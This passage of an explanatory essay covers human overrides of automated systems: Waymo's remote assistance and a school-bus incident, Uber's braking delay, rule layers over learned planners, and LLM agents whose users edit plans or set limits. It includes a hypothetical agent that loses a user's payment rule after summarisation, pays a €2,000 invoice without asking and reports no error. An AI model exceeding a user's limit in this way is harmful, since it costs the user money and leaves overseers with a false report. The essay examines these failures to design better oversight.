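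Markey had also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo withheld this information as confidential on 17 February 2026, five weeks after the Austin incident. The public learned of the agent's "No" from the NTSB two weeks later. Motional said it had had no such events. Markey has since written to NHTSA that the industry is "in urgent need of federal oversight".

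His staff treat frequent human help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers it more important whether the car and the remote assistant together are safe enough. A fleet that sends many questions and gets good answers could be safer than one that rarely sends any. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is the company's own comparison, but it covers the cars and remote staff together. It cannot show whether the remote answers helped, and it leaves out illegal passes that injured nobody.

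Waymo logs every exchange between an agent and a car, so it could replay the logged scenes in a simulator, once with the agent's answer and once without, to estimate how often an answer changes the plan and whether for better or worse. It could not reasonably ignore answers about school buses at random on the road, as Zalando did with its managers' discounts.

Remote answers can also affect later trips. Motional writes that plans reviewed by its staff can become "high-confidence training data". As with the managers' discounts, the planner could then learn people's mistakes. If a company used the Austin answer to label the video, it would be training its software to treat an active school bus as an inactive one.

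### Limits that don't depend on recognising a bus

In November 2025, Austin's school district requested a much blunter override, asking Waymo to stop operating when pupils usually travel to and from school. The request is described in an email from a NHTSA official, Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026), *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

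A limit on hours is crude, and Waymo would have lost rides at a busy time of day, but it doesn't require the software or an agent to interpret a bus's signals correctly. The limit would very probably have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. while a bus was picking up pupils.

Koopman lists less costly options. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or had the cars avoid school buses, whose locations some schools publish through tracking apps. The second option would not restrict the planner anywhere else, but it would fail whenever a bus was missing from the app.

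### Uber's one-second delay

Designers' rules can do harm too, even when they work as intended. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructs what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then switched between several categories, including unknown object and bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

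A built-in rule then held back the braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the software raised too many false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard or find another path, and the person in the driver's seat time to take over. When it ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. Another rule allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

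Some simplified arithmetic shows what a second is worth. Suppose a car is travelling at 18 metres per second, about 40 mph, and is 1.2 seconds from a person, or 21.6 metres. With a deceleration of a metres per second squared over a distance d, its speed at impact is

**√(18² − 2ad)**

If the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it hits the person at 4.6 metres per second, about 10 mph. If it waits a second before braking, it has only 3.6 metres left and hits them at 16.5 metres per second, about 37 mph. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so the true difference would be smaller. But the example shows how a rule based only on whether a collision is avoidable can lose most of the benefit of braking.

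In terms of the value formula, Uber's delay was a bet that the software would often overestimate the value of braking. Waiting avoids an unnecessary hard stop when an alarm is false, but loses the most valuable second of braking when it is real. Even if only one alarm in a thousand is real, the delay does net harm if losing that second does more harm than 999 unnecessary hard stops. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle real emergencies.

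The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as one of the contributing factors. The delay was therefore one of several weaknesses. It would have been hard to recognize as a weakness before the crash, because on ordinary days its visible effect was a smoother ride. Uber removed the delay afterwards.

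### A rule layer that replaces bad plans

SafetyNet, which Vitelli and colleagues presented in 2021, uses built-in rules to intervene when its learned planner fails to react to danger, whereas Uber's rule delayed the car's reaction.

The planner was a neural network trained to imitate 300 hours of expert human driving. Like the robot policies described earlier, it could behave unpredictably in unfamiliar scenes, so the team placed a layer of hand-written rules between the planner and the car. The layer checks, among other things, whether the car can physically follow each plan and whether the plan would lead to a collision. If a plan fails, the layer substitutes one that passes; otherwise, the car follows the original plan unchanged. The layer resembles the shields described earlier, except that it judges a whole planned path instead of a single action.

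In simulation, the layer cut the planner's collisions by 95%. The system also drove a real car in central San Francisco.

The result is strong evidence that simple rules can catch many of a learned planner's worst mistakes. But a rule layer can only be as good as its information about the surroundings. In Tempe, a collision check would have received the same shifting classifications and wrong predictions as the rest of Uber's software, and might not have reacted much before the last 1.2 seconds. A fall in collisions also doesn't measure how often a layer stops the car unnecessarily, the problem that had led Uber to add its delay.

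A check for collisions and physical feasibility would not have stopped the Waymo car in Austin either, because the car could follow its plan without hitting anyone. Stopping it would have required a rule specific to school buses and reliable information about whether the bus's signals were on.

### Rule layers in the fleets of 2026

The companies' letters to Markey show that similar onboard checks are now standard and apply to people's suggestions as well as the software's own plans. Motional's cars propose a plan, and an agent may approve it or suggest something else, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car carries out the manoeuvre only if its own check shows that the manoeuvre is safe at that moment. Nuro writes that its system overrides human input that could create a risk. Zoox makes the strongest claim, that its vehicle "would not act upon any resulting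 guidance that conflicts with reality".

None of the letters gives a figure comparable to SafetyNet's 95%. The companies don't report how often a check rejects a person's suggestion, how many rejected suggestions were safe, or how many unsafe ones got through. No car can fully meet Zoox's promise either, because a car detects reality only through its sensors and software. When those are uncertain, the car may not detect the conflict.

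Tesla limits what remote staff can do rather than relying only on checks of each input. Staff can take over a car only at 2 mph or less and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. The system also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command. These limits apply even if the person completely misjudges the scene, so they limit the damage, though a car at 10 mph can still injure someone.

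At May Mobility, by contrast, human approval widens the vehicle's options. The vehicles have a set of pre-approved behaviours, and remote staff can approve a choice outside that set. Here, as in Waymo's driveway example, a person relaxes a built-in limit so that a car doesn't stay stuck behind an obstacle its designers hadn't foreseen. Huelden and colleagues recommended much the same division of labour for Zalando's prices.

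A mistaken "No" from a remote agent can put a child in front of a moving car, while a mistaken discount only reduces a retailer's profit, so designers of self-driving cars have to decide for each limit whether a person may lift it. A car could let an agent waive the rule against using private driveways but remain stopped near a stopped school bus until its own sensors show that the lights are off and the stop arms have folded in. The car would then sometimes wait behind a broken-down bus until somebody came to move it.

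## AI agents whose users edit the plan or set standing limits

An AI agent built on a language model takes most of its users' input as ordinary text, whereas a self-driving car's software has a fixed way of using each kind of help from a remote assistant, such as an answer to a question or a choice of lane. Users can rewrite any step of the agent's plan or give it a rule for the whole job in their own words, but these instructions constrain the agent only as far as the model follows them.

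### How an agent plans in text

A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. To turn it into an agent, engineers connect it to ordinary software, often called a *harness*. The harness gives the model the user's request, a list of tools such as a web browser or a customer database, and a record of earlier steps. The model writes its reasoning, then a command for one of the tools. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

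The plan is part of this text. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, who study agents that operate phones and computers through the screen, write a single step as

**π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) × π(a | x, z)**

Here x is the model's entire input, z is the reasoning it writes, including its plan for the next step, and a is the action. The model produces the reasoning from the input, then the action from both.

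A user who edits the plan replaces z with a different text, z′. The action still comes from the model's probabilities, now π(a | x, z′). A good model will usually follow the edited plan, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Diffuser, by contrast, ensures that the finished path includes a pinned waypoint.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The harness can also enforce a limit itself. If a user forbids payments above €500, the harness can check the amount in every payment command and block any above that limit, whatever the model writes.

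The same rule given as an instruction only makes a forbidden payment less likely, even when the user phrases it as absolute. If the model breaks the rule once in a thousand actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once.

Enforced limits cover only what a program can check. Software can compare an amount with a limit of 500, but it can't easily determine whether an email is tactless. A check on the payment tool also won't detect an expensive subscription that the agent signs up for through a website. Many of the rules people care about remain written instructions because nobody knows how to write a check for them.

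*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) offered people both kinds of override in one experiment. Before an action ran, some participants could type feedback, and the model would then propose another action. They could also pick the action and fill in its details themselves, and the software would carry it out directly. Participants used this binding option 445 times and gave feedback 254 times.

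Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an open-source research agent, also mixes the two. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a lead model, the orchestrator, that directs other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. Work starts only after the user presses a button or types "accept", and the system prompts the user to approve high-stakes actions.

The rule on when to ask for help during a task, however, is a written instruction. The orchestrator decides who should take each step by reading short descriptions of the agents and the user. The developers worded the user's description so that the orchestrator asks the user for help only when it needs something clarified or after other agents have failed. They had no data on when to interrupt someone, so they chose the wording by trying the system out.

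### Editing a plan before it runs

Magentic-UI presents its plan as a list of steps in plain language. A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but fewer users could understand it. Users can edit the steps directly or send a message asking for a change. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it.

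Mozannar and colleagues hypothesise that when users and agents plan together, fewer corrections are needed later and success is more likely. He and colleagues' experiment had less encouraging results. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing attention checks. For each participant, an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

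The table shows how often the agent ended with a correct result. The second column is the researchers' rating, out of 5, of the agent's original plan.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
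| Flight booking | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but editing the plan had significant effects in two tasks, one good and one bad.

In the currency task, the agent put two transactions into one step. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so it dropped the second transaction. People who could check the actions but not edit the plan never got a correct result, because the interface didn't let them add a step once the agent had started. Splitting the step before the agent started fixed the problem, but few of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

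In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and users' edits made it worse. Under the value formula, changing a good plan loses value without avoiding any error.

The researchers' ratings of the edited plans fell in all three tasks that started with a perfect plan, partly because a plan rated 5 can't be rated any higher. The repair task is better evidence that people edit badly, because its plan could have been improved, but editing lowered the average rating from 3.0 to between 2.7 and 2.9. He et al. excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans, so the whole group's edits were probably slightly worse than these figures suggest.

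Checking the actions helped significantly only with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants could correct the choice if they noticed the mismatch, but most didn't.

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. He and colleagues suggest that well-organised text misled them. Being able to edit didn't help people tell good plans from bad ones, and it lowered their confidence and increased their mental effort.

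One weakness of the trust measure is that it counts trust as correct only if the plan has the top rating, regardless of what happens afterwards. The credit card plan had a rating of 3 but worked 78% of the time without help, while the trip plan had a rating of 5 but worked 6% of the time. A participant who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have been marked wrong both times, despite correctly predicting the likely outcomes.

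GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models behind current agents, so the success rates are out of date. People may still struggle to spot flawed plans, though, because a stronger model's mistakes are likely to be rarer and to look at least as plausible.

### Revising a plan that is already running

A participant who noticed the missing currency transaction halfway through had no way to add it. Plover, a research system that operates a computer using screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard, allows this kind of repair. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, write the plan at time t as

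**P_t = (C_t, U_t)**

where C_t contains the steps the agent has completed and U_t the steps still to come. When somebody corrects the agent, the planner writes a new plan under the condition

**C_{t+1} = C_t**

Only unfinished steps can change. If the agent has finished two of five steps and the user objects to the third, the planner can rewrite the third step alone, the third and fourth, or everything from the third onward. This avoids a common problem in which agents that take corrections only as new messages replan the whole job and repeat finished work.

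Freezing a step keeps a record of it but doesn't undo its effects. If the second step sent a form to the wrong office, the new plan needs another step to recall the form.

Plover's users can edit the steps of its plan, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot, for example by circling the right menu. Plover turns an instruction or a drawing into a proposed new plan, marks what has changed, and waits for the user to approve it. It also proposes a repair by itself if it keeps repeating the same actions while the screen barely changes.

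Six people with experience of similar software each tried an early prototype for 30 to 60 minutes, in sessions that included an error the researchers had planted. All six found drawing more precise than words for pointing at something on the screen, but several weren't sure how a drawing would affect the plan. Venkatesan and colleagues used these findings to shape the design, but did not test the finished system with users.

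The team tested Plover on 38 computer tasks from OSWorld-Verified that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet had reportedly failed. Without help, Plover did not fully complete 26 of them. The paper's first author then reran those 26, stepping in when something went wrong. This time Plover fully completed 17, partly completed 6 and failed 3. The author made about two corrections per task, each of which took less than 30 seconds.

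Venkatesan and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on what such repairs can achieve, since an ordinary user would know the system less well. Some of the successes may also have come from a second attempt rather than from the corrections. Plover completed 12 of the 38 tasks without help, although the earlier agent had failed them all, and the team didn't rerun the other 26 without corrections to see how many would have succeeded anyway.

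Two of the three tasks that the author couldn't rescue had started from a bad plan. Later steps built on the early mistakes, so changing the remaining steps was no longer enough. Venkatesan and colleagues conclude that some failures need intervention while the agent is still planning, the stage at which He and colleagues' participants had so much trouble.

Another test suggests why bad plans are hard to spot. In 25 unaided runs, Plover could carry out 97% of its planned steps, but its plans covered only 62% of the phases in a reference run and matched their order only 41% of the time. A plan could differ from the reference runs and still be good, because they came from a program that explored the screens partly at random. But a plan can evidently have the wrong structure even when every step is workable, and someone who checks it one step at a time may approve it.

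### Giving an agent a prepared plan

The results of these experiments depend on whether a good plan helps an agent and whether users can produce one. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested the first question separately in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* Their agents handled exchanges, returns and other requests in a simulated shop, and the benchmark scored the result regardless of whether the agent claimed to have finished.

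In some runs, the agent received a plan that somebody had written for that task. In others, it received a sham plan with the same number of words and the same packaging, made of words from the shop's policy in random order. Any difference in results should therefore come from the plan's content. Across 265 matched pairs of runs, with four models and 23 tasks, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% confidence interval 1.15 to 13.36). A rough calculation suggests that the more usual 95% interval would start at about zero.

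The gain varied widely by model. It was about 13 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo, 4 for Doubao Pro, and slightly below zero for Kimi. Without either of the first two models, the interval around the average gain includes zero. The gain was also larger on tasks with more steps, at 13 points compared with 2 on simpler ones, but this comes from a single split of the 23 tasks.

Who wrote the plans matters, but Zhang and colleagues don't name the writer. They report that somebody prepared the plans by hand before the runs, and they have no record of what information that person could see. Their software checked the plans for fragments copied from hidden parts of the tasks, but this check wouldn't catch a paraphrase.

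One published plan, for a customer exchanging a water bottle and a lamp, ranks the preferred power supplies for the lamp and tells the agent what to do if the customer changes their mind. This suggests that the writer knew the task well. Users planning their own errand may know that much, but a shop manager writing instructions for customers who haven't yet been in touch would not. The 7 points are therefore a better guide to plans written by such users than to instructions written by a manager.

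The comparison also shows only that a meaningful plan beats gibberish, so a human plan might do no better than any other sensible plan. Qwen Turbo, for example, did about as well with its own plan as with a human one. The other three models did worse on average with their own plans, though the differences could be due to chance.

### A correct plan followed by the wrong action

An agent can fail even with a good plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where it had a top-rated plan, about a third. In nearly half of these failures it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly half it couldn't produce a valid action at all.

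The agents in Cai and colleagues' study use a much newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and still sometimes act against their own plans. In one example, the agent reasons that it should tap a visible "+" button, but its command opens an app instead. The researchers collected 23 cases, all at the first step of a task, in which a baseline model stated a valid next step and then tried to open an app.

They then held the plan constant by giving each model the same screen and the baseline's exact reasoning, so that it only had to produce the action. The baseline, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, chose the correct action in 13 of the 23 cases (56.5%). Three versions with additional training on matching actions to plans got 22, 23 and 23 right.

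The researchers selected 23 cases that the baseline had failed. It got 13 of them right on another attempt with the same reasoning, so some of the original failures were probably unstable. The selection also makes the baseline look worse compared with the other models than it would on ordinary cases.

A broader test used 8,444 recorded phone screens and gave the models only the overall goal. When software could compare the action with the stated plan, they matched 83.7% of the time for the baseline and 89.7% for PACT, the full method. The retrained version that got 22 of the 23 selected cases right matched 80.0% of the time, less often than the baseline, so doing well on those cases did not guarantee following plans in general.

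If an agent had a 90% chance of matching its plan at each step, and the steps were independent, it would follow a ten-step plan exactly only about a third of the time. Agents can recover from some mismatches, but a user who approves a ten-step plan shouldn't assume that all ten steps will happen as written.

Part of the problem comes from how reinforcement learning penalizes mistakes. During training, the model writes eight responses to the same screen, and the software gives each one a reward. Training then makes every word of the responses with below-average rewards less likely, including the reasoning. If the plan was right and only the action was wrong, the model learns to avoid both.

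In these cases, PACT exempts the words of the correct plan from the penalty and trains the model to prefer the correct action over the wrong one when both follow the same reasoning. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, successes rose from 70 to 80.

The model wrote the plans in this study itself, so the results don't show how faithfully an agent follows a user's edit. The model could be less likely to follow an edit that fits badly with the reasoning around it. But it might follow a clear, specific instruction from a user more closely than a vague plan of its own.

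Following plans more faithfully also helps only if the plans are good. Cai and colleagues apply their two changes only when the plan agrees with a known correct action. An agent in everyday use has no known correct action to check a user's edit against. If it has learned to follow plans closely, it will also follow bad edits closely, such as the ones that spoiled the alarm task.

### Limits that drop out of the text

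A standing instruction can guide the agent only while it remains in the text the model receives. That text has a length limit, which a long job may exceed. The harness then has to remove older material or replace it with a summary, often written by a model.

Suppose a user starts a job by telling an agent, "Ask me before paying any invoice over €500." After several hundred invoices, the harness summarises the conversation. The summary lists the payments made and the suppliers still to check but leaves out the rule. The agent then pays a €2,000 invoice without asking, and reports no error because the rule is no longer in its context. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives ten summaries is about 60%.

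A summary that omits a rule drops the override and leaves no sign that the rule existed. This can make the loss harder to trace than a failed forced plan in SQL Server, which leaves a reason code.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how easily an agent can miss its instructions. Their harness inserted the plan when the agent handled the customer's first message. In 24 of the 307 runs that should have had a real plan, the agent never received it because the conversation ended before that point. All such runs in the main comparison failed, and without a record of the inserted text, the plans would have seemed ineffective. The researchers had kept a record, so they could repeat the comparison using only the 240 pairs in which both agents received their text. The gain was almost the same, at 7.50 points.

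The same study tested an automatic check that reviewed each run after it ended. It used the same model as the agent and could reject a result the agent claimed was complete. It rejected 61% of the wrong results in the shop tasks and 17% of the correct ones. But it received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, so it couldn't apply a limit the customer had stated only at the start of a long conversation. It also ran too late to stop a refund the agent had already issued.

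Plover's planner keeps the whole history of the plan but only the three most recent screenshots, so a correction that has become a step in the plan lasts longer than information that appeared only on an earlier screen. Users can also take over the mouse and do part of the job by hand, but Plover doesn't yet add these actions to the plan. The planner may then continue from a list of steps that no longer matches what has happened.

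One of Plover's features could help users notice a lost instruction. After each revision, the screen shows a short summary of the agent's understanding of what the user wants. Users who check the summary and see that a rule is missing can restore it.

A harness can store standing limits outside the conversation and insert them every time it calls the model, so that they are not lost when the conversation is summarized. The model may still violate them. Stored instructions can also remain in force after they are no longer needed. Magentic-UI lets users save a plan and run it again, which suits a routine such as booking a shuttle to work. If the user changed the pick-up point for one day and then saved the plan, the next booking will use the changed point unless somebody edits it. SAP's firming flag keeps a clerk's correction in force in much the same way.

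An agent can break a user's limit because the limit is no longer in its context, because the model misread it, or because the agent didn't follow a plan that respected it. Restating the limit fixes only the first problem. A check in the harness can block the action in all three cases, if someone can express the limit in code.
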